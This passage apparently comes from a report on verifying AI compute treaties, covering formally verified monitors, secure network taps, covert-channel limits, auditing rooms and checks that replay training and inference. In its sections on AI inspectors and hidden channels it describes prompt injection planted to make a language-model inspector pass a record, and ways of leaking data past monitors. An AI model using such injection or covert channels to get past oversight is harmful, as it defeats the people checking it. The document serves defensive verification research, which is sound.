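In the xv6 project, a theorem about recovery from power cuts initially did not show that saved files would survive, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An AI agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read that far. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the theorem before publishing their results. The same mistake in a monitor could leave both states with a valid proof but no assurance that the monitor's records would survive a power cut.

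Secrecy needs its own specification, because refinement does not generally preserve it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives the example of a specification that requires a program to return some integer, which a program can satisfy by returning a secret number. The prover should therefore demand a separate proof that changing the secrets cannot change what the verifier sees. Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for seL4, but the xv6 theorem does not rule out leaks between programs.

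Even a secrecy proof may leave out timing. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, read protected data by exploiting features that make processors faster. They broke the assumption that a program can learn only what the processor's official instructions reveal. Similarly, a gate that releases every hash correctly could still leak information if it sends some slightly late, since each delay could carry a bit.

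Philipp used testing tools to check the timing of some of his encryption code because his proofs did not cover it. *Granite* (2026) goes further, presenting a method for proving what a program and its processor reveal in each clock cycle. But the method relies on an unproved tool to write out the final circuit description, and proofs about clock cycles do not cover power consumption or radio emissions.

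Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Software proofs usually assume that memory keeps a value until something overwrites it. Researchers showed that in memory from three major manufacturers, repeatedly accessing one address could corrupt data at nearby addresses, a fault known as Rowhammer. Google's security researchers then built two working attacks that used the fault to gain privileges on a computer. A software proof that assumed reliable memory would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to a computer with this fault.

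Tests can find some differences between a model and real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on their model and on a software emulator, a commercial circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model completed disk requests in order, but the emulator sometimes changed the order, so they had to revise the model and the proof. Such tests are good at catching accidental errors, but hardware with a trojan that activates only on a secret trigger would probably pass all of them.

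### Proving that an AI model is safe

A correct monitor does not make the AI model it watches safe. The gate's specification fits in a sentence, but nobody has written an agreed formal specification for "this model will not help cause a disaster". Whether a model would help cause one depends on people and events outside the computer.

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system's actions stay within agreed limits, using a mathematical model of its environment. Others doubt that anyone could make such a model accurate enough. Philipp's proofs could not cover even the appearance of a messaging program, because no formal requirement could express whether its interface looked acceptable.

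The two states can verify a monitor without settling this dispute. They could prove that it hashes the right weights and records the right test score, and still disagree about whether the test was a good one.

### How far AI has cut the cost

For decades, the main argument against formal verification was that proofs took too much labour to write. By 2026, AI agents had taken over much of that work.

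| Software | What the proof covers | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (about 9,300 lines) | The kernel does what its specification says | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 (6,657 lines) | The kernel runs safely, and selected programs behave correctly on it | 102 days and under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers |
| FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers | The code has no errors such as overflows or reads outside its memory | About six hours of supervision, against about six weeks for a junior developer |

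If the two xv6 researchers had worked full-time for all 102 days, they would have spent just under one person-year, or about a twentieth of the effort on seL4. This comparison is rough because the proofs cover different properties. Philipp estimates a similar saving, by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls his single comparison with a human developer illustrative.

These savings depended on expert guidance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of instructions. Their agents were good at completing proofs but poor at finding the right concepts to organise them. They sometimes spent days producing material without getting closer to a result.

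Smaller models have also improved. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, a model with about seven billion weights proved 52% of 660 theorems from seL4. The previous best result was 27%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. A monitor with only half its theorems proved could still be insecure, because there could be a flaw in the unproved part. For a similar reason, *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, counts only complete solutions.

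If proofs took less work, a monitor would also be easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 alters the machine code and breaks parts of the proof. The researchers moved to a new version 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes, and the slowest repair took about 12 hours. A treaty monitor would need security updates for years. If its proof could be repaired that quickly, the two sides would probably spend longer agreeing on changes to the specification than waiting for a new proof.

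## Monitoring without any processor that both sides trust

A formal proof covers a monitor's design, but two rival states would still need a chip to run it on, and neither would trust a chip made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with a design in which each state relies only on its own processors. The parts that both must rely on are simple optical components that both can inspect.

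The most important of these is the splitter. To make the simplest kind, a manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres, so that light entering one fibre leaves through both. Each output carries the same signal at lower strength. A splitter has no electronics that could hide a trojan, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope.

Suppose an American device in a Chinese data centre hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to Washington. China puts a splitter on the outgoing fibre, hashes the same traffic on a Chinese processor and compares the results. The American device may contain trojans, but if it puts a stolen byte into its messages, China will see a mismatch. This works because the same traffic always has exactly one correct hash. China could not use this method to check a device whose reports could correctly be written in more than one way.

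### Where to put the taps

A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between the machines inside it east-west. In principle, taps on the north-south links would be enough, because every instruction, question and answer has to cross the boundary. The verifier would require the incoming data and the declared work to account for all the outgoing data.

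North-south traffic is also light. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 GPUs serving a chatbot send out less than one gigabit a second, and that a site with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 gigabits, or 75 gigabytes, a second. A single H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips.

Stock exchanges already use such taps. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, because regulators require complete records and some traders try to disguise what they do. However, everyone involved accepts the exchange's own equipment.

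Some legitimate traffic can't be checked by re-running the computation. For example, a re-run won't reproduce the chip temperatures and fan speeds that a data centre reports to its engineers, so a prover could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to the agreement, which would have to limit how much of this data the data centre may send out.

### One packet through the gateway

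The Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the answer leaves in packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds the words, and a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information.

Headers contain fields that the sender can fill in freely. When two computers open a connection, each picks a random starting number for counting the data it sends, and a dishonest server could put 32 bits of a secret message there instead. Computers also choose port numbers, which sort their connections. A customer can convey one bit by picking port 5001 rather than 5000, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

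The gateway therefore contains an active warden, a device that rewrites such fields as packets pass through. It replaces the starting number with another and shifts all later counts by the same amount, so the connection still works. It also sets unused padding to zeros. The new starting numbers have to be random rather than set by a fixed rule, because an outsider who could predict them could hijack connections. However, whoever picks the numbers could hide messages in them.

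The two sides solve this with the shared coin flip mentioned earlier, shown here with only four bits.

1. The prover's device picks 1011 and the verifier's device picks 0110.
2. Each attaches a long random number to its choice, hashes the two together and sends the other side the hash.
3. Both reveal what they hashed, and each checks that it matches the hash it received.
4. They compare the choices bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101.

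To make the result 0000, the verifier would have to pick the same number as the prover, but it picks without knowing anything about the prover's number. Whatever the verifier picks, each of the 16 possible results corresponds to exactly one of the prover's 16 possible numbers, so if the prover picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely. By the same reasoning, the prover can't influence the result if the verifier picks at random, so each side needs to trust only its own random number generator.

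The side that reveals last can still work out the result before the other side does, and could pretend that its device had crashed if it disliked the number. The other side would notice the refusal to reveal, though, so a covert adversary could not do this often. The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait, and use them strictly in order.

After rewriting the header, the warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message. The verifier's hash processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets and sends the result out on a separate fibre. On the way, the hash passes through the prover's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light with its own timing. This removes anything the verifier's device may have hidden in the timing or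 colour of the light.

| Part | Who might abuse it | How the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Either side | Both watch its output through splitters and know which random numbers it should use |
| Hash processor | The verifier, to send out secrets | The prover recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic |
| Re-timing equipment | The prover, to alter or drop hashes | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what came out |
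| Splitters and one-way links | Whoever installed them | Both sides inspect them |

If a hash covers too little data, the verifier could guess that data, as with the short log entries described earlier. Chatbots often send one token per packet, so if the rest of the payload were predictable, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing packets in groups of, say, 100.

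### What still gets through the gateway

Re-timing doesn't stop the prover from varying how many packets it sends. If the warden holds packets for 10 milliseconds on a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes can accumulate. The number of packets in each hold can then convey about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of the packets could convey far more, because the prover controls every outgoing connection and can mix the packets in any pattern.

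Both channels close if the warden sends a fixed number of packets for each connection, always in the same order. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to cut the capacity substantially but give no figure. In his separate research note on taps, Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second would still get through the north-south links. He considers the uncertainty about this number the most important open question in deciding whether these taps are enough by themselves.

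The prover can also leak data by faking hardware failures. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point at which it breaks off can convey 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 GPUs, so the prover could send about 1,250 bits a day, which they round to 1 kbit. Their estimate leaves out the information conveyed by the choice of which answers to interrupt. If the prover could pick any 96 of the day's 17 billion requests, the total would rise to about 4 kbit, which is still only 500 characters of text. The warden could counter this by adding fake failures, which an accomplice outside could not tell from the prover's signals.

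A few hundred bits a day can't carry a model, but they could carry a short result from a secret computation, such as a decision or a password. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, because customers' questions can contain anything. All these channels carry far less than a prover could hide in the wording of the model's answers. The verifier can limit those hidden messages only by re-running the computation.

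### Simulations and hardware tests

Cankaya and colleagues simulated their design in Python at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a link of 100 gigabits a second. Python is slow, and other engineers have built some of the parts at full speed, so the gap is less serious than it looks. Xing and colleagues made an active warden from a programmable network switch that ran at 100 gigabits a second, but it had a single owner. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation also did not test whether the combination of coin flips, splitters and rival processors can withstand an attack. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

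In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design, an engineering firm, reports tests of the hashing step on real hardware, using a link of 400 gigabits a second. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but only with some algorithms. No algorithm kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes, which a full link carries at a rate of 595 million a second. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second. Amodo left tests of FPGAs, the type of chip that Cankaya and colleagues favour, for later.

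Chatbot answers travel in packets of about 200 bytes, well below the size at which Amodo's server kept up. This hardly matters at the boundary, because a tap covering 256 GPUs needs to handle less than one gigabit a second there, but it would matter more on busy links.

The choice of algorithm is a more serious problem. The two fast ones, AES-GMAC and SipHash, need a secret key. If the verifier keeps the key to itself, the prover can't recompute the fingerprints and check that nothing else is leaving. If the verifier shares it, the prover could substitute a different record with the same fingerprint, because neither algorithm is designed to prevent this once the key is known. The third algorithm in the tests, BLAKE3, needs no key, but it reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. An FPGA may avoid this trade-off. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 410 gigabits a second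 with SHA-3, a standard hash function, would use about 13% of a chip that costs around $4,000.

Two larger projects are under way. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit monitors to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan its attacks on the system without showing them to Lucid, a start-up, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

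Lucid's project will test a different design from the one in this section. It relies partly on attestation by the chips, and it records statistics about network traffic rather than hashes of the contents. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty. The project's most useful contribution may still be its independent attackers, because designers rarely find all the flaws in their own work. Lucid cites a review in which Amodo graded the secure installation of taps, physical security and the security of the machines that re-run computations as "not on track".

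### Answering a challenge

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the verifier can challenge a hash. The prover would then have to bring the matching records to the auditing environment, a sealed and guarded group of computers inside the prover's data centre.

The prover has to keep careful track of its traffic, because the gateway splits the stream without regard to where answers begin and end. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the prover sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover must supply both, along with the questions that led to them.

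1. The verifier sends the number of the challenged hash through a one-way fibre, with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The prover watches the fibre through a splitter to make sure that nothing comes back.
2. The prover supplies the recorded packets, a note of what they contain, and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the model and software version.
3. Splitters copy everything to three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
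4. Each cluster checks that the packets match the hash, repeats the computation, and judges whether the rules allowed it.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves through the prover's re-timing equipment, and both sides receive a copy.

If nothing is wrong, the verdict contains only the challenged hash. If there is a violation, it could also point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

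Requiring the clusters to agree protects the prover's secrets, but it also lets a guilty prover delay. It could have its cluster reject every accusation, even well-founded ones. No verdict would then leave the room, and the disagreement would trigger an investigation, turning a clear violation into a technical dispute. The third party's cluster can't outvote the prover's, but it would at least show investigators which cluster disagreed with the others.

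### Using a fast machine that nobody trusts

The verifier needs AI chips to repeat an AI model's work, but it may not be able to make its own. The draft proposes dividing the job between a small computer that the verifier trusts and a fast machine that it doesn't. The small computer sends instructions to the fast machine without ever revealing the expected answer.

The small trusted computer sends the fast machine only the question, not the prover's answer, and compares the two answers itself. Suppose the prover claims that 37 × 41 is 1,527, when the correct answer is 1,517. If the fast machine were secretly rigged to help the prover and received the claim, it would confirm it. Given only 37 × 41, it could still return a wrong answer, but it would have to guess which one the prover had claimed. In practice, the question would be a model and a prompt, and the answer would be a long list of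 numbers from inside the model, which nobody could guess. The trusted computer only has to compare numbers, so it can be small enough for formal verification.

The prover could get around this protection because it supplies the prompt and settings for the re-run. It could hide a hint about the false answer in them, and a machine it had rigged could look for that hint. The verifier could make this harder by buying its fast machines from several suppliers and choosing one at random for each challenge.

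### AI inspectors

Repeating a computation shows that a certain model produced a certain answer, but not whether the answer served a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Under the same draft's proposal, the AI inspector agents mentioned earlier would judge that from inside the auditing environment.

It cites three precedents. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude that reads measurements such as a chip's power use and temperature and judges whether the chip was training a model or only running one. Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use the company's models and gives staff only general summaries. Clio can detect coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't let its findings trigger penalties automatically. In the third system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

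The main weakness is that the prover supplies the text that the inspector, a language model, reads. The model can treat that text as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. A prover could plant a passage that causes the inspector to pass the record, and could test it beforehand on a copy of the same model. However, because the prover has committed to its records, the verifier can challenge them again years later with a better inspector. An inspector in 2029 might detect a trick that worked in 2027, although by then it could be too late to stop the harm.

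A more basic problem is that the three clusters must agree. If they all use the same inspector, their verdicts will match, but a trick that fools one will fool all three. If each uses a different inspector, they will sometimes disagree about borderline cases, and each disagreement blocks the verdict and starts an investigation. The parties could reduce disputes by having inspectors report only flagrant cases, but the inspectors would then miss subtle ones.

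Random sampling also makes it harder to recognise the purpose behind a set of requests. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of friendly posts about a new bridge, none of them suspicious by itself. An inspector that sees one request in several million would probably never see two posts from the same campaign. To find the pattern, it would have to examine related records together, as Clio does, so the prover would have to bring far more data into the room.

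The verifier could misuse an inspector too, for example by asking whether the prover's training code uses a particular technique. An inspector limited to four possible answers reveals at most two bits at a time, but a single "true" could give away a valuable trade secret. The parties would therefore have to agree on which questions to allow, as well as which answers.

### Shared flaws and leaks to the verifier

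Three clusters are safer than one only if they fail independently. A cheating prover already controls its own cluster, so it has to fool the other two. If each of those had a 1% chance of having a flaw the prover could exploit, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both did would be one in 10,000. If any such flaw would be in software that both clusters run, the chance would be 1%.

Independence is hard because most advanced chips come from a few factories and most AI software builds on the same few programs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for separate suppliers, hardware and software, but the precedents it cites were not tests of how well this works. SAFER PATH, a project that ran programs on several untrusted processors and compared the results, used 30 identical cores on a single chip in its prototype.

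The auditing environment poses the greatest risk to the prover, because the verifier's cluster handles model weights and customers' data there. According to the draft, a leak of just a few bits could matter. A malicious cluster could use faults to leak them, by disagreeing on purpose whenever a certain bit of a secret was 1.

The draft budgets one bit of leakage for each such fault, which is too low. Suppose the parties make 3,000 challenges a day and tolerate ten unexplained faults. A malicious cluster could choose which ten challenges to spoil in about 2⁹⁴ ways, so it could leak about 94 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in three days. One remedy would be to keep the details inside the room and report only the number of faults at the end of each day, which would reveal less than four bits.

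The room also needs protection against radio signals and other physical leaks. It could be as small as three server racks, which makes much heavier shielding practical than for a whole data centre. Every data centre would need its own auditing environment, or the prover would have to send its secrets to a shared one. The draft leaves some practical questions open, including how to supply the room with power securely and which device should feed in data and code. Repairs would also be awkward, because the prover can't let the verifier's computers leave once they have held its weights, just as a nuclear state won't hand over a box that has held warhead data.

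### Leaks past the taps

The prover could also bypass the taps by having its chips signal to a receiver outside the building through radio waves, sound, heat or small changes in the power they draw. Taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication, as *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published this survey in 2026.

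In the later draft, Cankaya summarises that survey and identifies radio and power lines as the physical channels with the highest capacity. He recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines. Shielded rooms for secret government work already exist, but they are designed to leak almost nothing, and workers assemble and test many of the filters by hand. Covering data centres on a national scale would require cheaper equipment that factories could mass-produce.

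He thinks keeping each hidden channel below about a kilobit a second is much more realistic than eliminating it. The table shows what the different estimates would mean for text and for the two-terabyte model in the earlier example.

| Hidden channel | Plain text it could carry in a day | Time to send the two-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Faked failures, 1 kbit a day | About 20 words | About 44 million years |
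| All north-south links after the warden, 100 bits a second | About 180,000 words | About 5,000 years |
| A physical leak of 1 kbit a second | About 1.8 million words | About 500 years |

These limits would stop a prover from smuggling out a model it had trained in secret, but not from using a hidden model to write propaganda, because 1.8 million words is enough for tens of thousands of social media posts a day. Walls and power lines could therefore be a greater weakness than the gateway when enforcing rules about use.

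Guards would also have to watch for simpler methods, such as a technician carrying the two-terabyte model out on a single drive. The design therefore depends on continuously checking who enters the data centre, what they bring and which machines they touch.

### Links inside and between data centres

The gateway also misses work whose results never leave the building. A prover could train a forbidden model and use it at the same site, and the gateway would record only the questions and answers. Cankaya suggests adding taps inside the data centre as a second line of defence. Taps on the storage network would show when machines load models and data or save checkpoints. Traffic between the AI chips is too heavy to record in full, so taps there would record random samples.

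Splitters don't work on all of these links, because chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires. A tap on copper has to receive the electrical signal, decode it and send it on, which delays the traffic and requires help from the companies that make the equipment. Cankaya expects such taps to need at least a year of work before anyone can manufacture them. The groups of directly linked chips are also growing. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without its traffic passing through a tap between groups.

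Traffic between data centres is hard to monitor because it leaves the guarded area. A company that trains one model at two sites sends huge volumes of partial results between them, and the verifier must ensure that none of it secretly goes to a third site. A reader of the draft suggested comparing the hashes of what leaves one data centre with the hashes of what arrives at the other. Cankaya replied that recording everything would be expensive and proposed randomly sampling the traffic on each fibre so that the prover can't predict which link the verifier will check or when. He also expects future data centres to be large enough that companies won't need to split a run between sites.

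That expectation may prove wrong, particularly if an agreement gives companies a reason to spread their work out. Matching hashes would also be useful for the simpler task of tracking a finished model as it moves from the site that trained it to the sites that serve customers. A model is a single file, so its hash should be the same at both ends. But the verifier needs taps at both ends to compare the hashes, and an undeclared site has none.

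## Checking training and inference by running them again

Because a prover can commit to a false record, the verifier also needs replay, running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. But two honest runs of the same program often differ slightly. Rejecting every difference may therefore lead the verifier to accuse an honest prover, while tolerating small ones can let a dishonest prover pass off cheating as normal variation.

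### What a training transcript contains

Nobody can tell from a model's finished weights how much computation or which data went into training it. A training transcript is a record complete enough for someone else to repeat the run. It contains the training data in the order they were used, the code and its settings, the seeds, and the checkpoints. A seed is the starting number from which a program calculates its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same choices.

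1. During the run, the prover sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used since the last one.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
3. For each segment, the prover brings the opening checkpoint, the code and the data to the auditing environment.
4. The computers there repeat the training steps and compare the resulting weights with the closing checkpoint.

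An honest transcript forms an unbroken chain from random starting weights to the finished model and shows how many operations the run took. To hide the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example, a prover would need a false transcript that describes a shorter run but still ends in the weights the prover actually uses.

### What it costs to check 1% of a run

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

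Suppose the run in the example took 100,000 steps. Repeating 1% of them takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 300 chips for 116 days or 3,000 chips for 12 days. The assurance this provides depends on how often the prover saves a checkpoint, because shorter segments between checkpoints let the verifier spread the same work over more of the run.

| Steps between checkpoints | Segments the verifier can check | Chance of detection if 3% of segments are false | Storage for the weights |
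|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3% | 200 terabytes |
| 100 | 10 | 26% | 2,000 terabytes |
| 10 | 100 | 95% | 20,000 terabytes |

The storage figures are underestimates, because restarting a run also requires the running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights, and these can take up several times as much space as the weights. The prover could save space by storing a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps and sending hashes of the others, but it would then have to repeat about 500 steps on average to reach each challenged segment. For 100 challenges, that is half the original run.

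### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using transcripts of this kind to settle a different dispute, in which someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The real owner can produce a transcript. They argued that the thief would need at least as much computing as the original training to forge one, because working backwards from finished weights to believable earlier ones is harder than training forwards. They supported this with analysis and experiments but did not prove it for every possible forgery.

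Their verifier accepted a segment if the repeated run ended close to the recorded checkpoint, since hardware noise prevented an exact match. To save computation, it repeated only the segments with the largest weight changes, on the theory that a forged transcript would contain unusually large jumps.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged transcripts that passed verification, and in most of their tests this took less computation than honest training. The scheme let the forger alter the training data, and because it tolerated noise, the altered data only had to produce roughly the right result. But the forgery depended on a generous tolerance. In a test on a standard collection of small images, Zhang, Liu and colleagues allowed 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% difference in the result. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning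 is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, objected that the verifier sets these numbers, and found that the forgery failed when they cut both by a factor of ten.

Fang and colleagues broke the version with shorter segments too, though it had looked like a repair. Their forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. They again exploited the tolerance, which nobody knows how to set well because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects training. They also exploited the rule about large changes, since a forger who knows the rule can influence which segments the verifier checks.

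Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works. One gap is that different runs might lead to the same finished weights, and nobody has proved that finding a second such run must take a lot of computation. They did not find a practical attack that uses this gap.

### Proof of training data

A state hiding a forbidden run is a more dangerous forger than a thief, because it has the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than it used on the run. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, under which the verifier should be able to catch any forger whose computing needs are feasible, even one that uses more than the original training did.

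Their main fix is to make the prover commit to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops a forger from choosing starting weights close to the finished model or reordering the data to steer the run. In a treaty, the parties could generate the seed with a shared coin flip, so that the prover couldn't try thousands of seeds and commit to the one it liked best.

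They also found a way to test segments that uses little compute and doesn't require repeating them. For a short time, a model is better at predicting texts it has just trained on. Suppose its average prediction error on unseen texts is 3.0. Just after it trains on a batch, its error on that batch might be 2.8, and the gap of 0.2 would then shrink as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of open research models, the gap was largest at the first checkpoint after the batch, a pattern that a made-up checkpoint would lack.

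The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover secretly skipped. The verifier measures how much the gap grows for a set of unseen texts and finds the value that a tenth of them fall below. Skipped texts would behave like unseen ones, so if the prover skipped 30% of a batch, a tenth of those texts, or 3% of the batch, should fall below that value. If only 1% of the batch does, the prover can have skipped at most about 10%.

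Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch every published attack on proof-of-learning and add as little as 1.3% to the computation a run needs. They call the methods an opening proposal and don't claim provable robustness. Their largest Pythia model had a billion weights, a thousandth as many as the model in the example, although the memory effect became clearer as models grew. They also accept that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. A prover could therefore probably add a handful of banned documents to the training data undetected.

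| Assumption that failed | Who exploited it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The starting weights are random | Zhang and colleagues | Derive them from a seed that the prover can't choose |
| The logged training data are genuine | Zhang and colleagues | Commit to the data and their order before the run |
| A repeated run that ends close to the checkpoint shows that the segment is honest | Zhang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues | Require an exact match |
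| Forged segments contain the largest changes | Fang and colleagues | Pick segments at random after the prover has committed |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed a forgery-resistant version of proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem. Work in 2025 and 2026 has made the third repair more realistic by showing how honest runs can match exactly. A forger would then have to reach one exact set of weights, not just come close. Fang and colleagues give an intuition, not a proof, for why that is hard, using a small image-recognition network. Each image has 3,072 numbers, but a training step changes 270,000 weights, so altered images can produce only a tiny share of all possible weight changes. Exact matching restores the premise that an honest re-run gives the same result, but nobody has restored the claim of Jia and colleagues that forging a transcript must take as much work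 as training.

### Why honest runs differ

AI chips store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Two machines can therefore get different results from the same numbers, without either making a mistake, if they add them in a different order.

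Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up thousands of numbers for each entry in their results. The rounding error usually affects only the last digits. But in a language model, two candidates for the next token are sometimes almost tied, and a tiny error can change which one the model picks. Every later token is then based on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that put the same question to one large model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

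Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. If all of these stay the same, so does the result. Cankaya found real randomness only in routines where different parts of the chip add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on which part finishes first. In the tests, this affected only some models with heavily compressed weights.

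### Settling a dispute over a single step

*Verde* (2025) describes a system for customers who pay strangers to train a model. It uses refereed delegation, in which several trainers do the same job and, if their results differ, a referee with much less computing power finds out who is wrong. The system's software library, RepOps, controls the order of operations so that honest trainers get identical results.

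The referee can settle a dispute between two trainers by repeating a single training step. The trainers agree about the starting weights and disagree about the finished ones, so their weights must first differ at some step. To find it, the referee asks both for a hash of the weights at step 50,000 of 100,000. If the hashes match, it searches the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. It keeps halving the range this way and finds the step after 17 comparisons. In the example run, one step takes 30,000 chips 100 seconds, so 300 chips could repeat it in under three hours.

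A customer is protected only if at least one trainer is honest. *Verde* warns that trainers must be unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, for example from using the same data centre. To get this protection for a whole treaty-limited run, a verifier would have to arrange a second full run, which would double the cost.

The method looks more useful for disputes inside the auditing environment, where a guilty prover could block a verdict by making its own cluster produce a different result from the others. If the clusters' results differed for a segment of 1,000 steps, ten comparisons would identify the first step where they differed. The search could then continue within that step down to a calculation small enough for a simple, formally verified computer to check. The prover would find it hard to present a plain arithmetic error as a technical disagreement. The method can't settle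 disputes about whether the rules allowed the work.

### Checking a model's answers

A verifier needs to check inference because an approved model can do banned work and because training increasingly depends on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The answers therefore become training data, so if the verifier replayed only the weight updates, the prover could insert text from a banned source and claim that the model wrote it.

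Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that works even when two machines running the same computation get slightly different results. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems add a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "road" scores 4.8 and "bridge" 5.0, and their random numbers are 0.6 and 0.1. The totals are 5.4 and 5.1, so the model writes "road". A verifier with the same model and seed will get almost the same totals, perhaps 5.3997 and 5.1004. If the prover claims that the model wrote "bridge", the gap of about 0.3 is far too large to be a rounding error. If the two totals had been 5.4000 and 5.3999, either word would have been acceptable.

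The verifier feeds the question and the complete answer into the model together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, without generating the answer again. This typically processes three to five times as many tokens a second as generating the answer did.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in tests. The method could detect when a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, which a prover might do to free chips for undeclared work. It needed at most 300 tokens to distinguish the compressed model's output from the original's almost perfectly, even with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. If the provider also supplied a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the model, two tokens were enough. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text to detect.

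The fingerprints are sensitive, but they can't show that the model generated the text. A prover could write any text, run it through the model and record a valid fingerprint. The check on tokens covers this gap by tying each word to the seed.

Mixed hardware weakens the check. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of Nvidia chip as honest, their standard score could no longer detect a slight increase in randomness in one of the three models they tested. With the same model, one widely used program for running AI models deviated from the reference about as much as a provider that had compressed the working memory, and they excluded that program from their main results. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on such exclusions beforehand, because every program they accept as honest widens the range of deviations that a cheat could produce undetected.

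Honest providers also make real errors. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Replay would help a company find such a fault sooner, but under an agreement the verifier would find it too, and might mistake it for cheating.

### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

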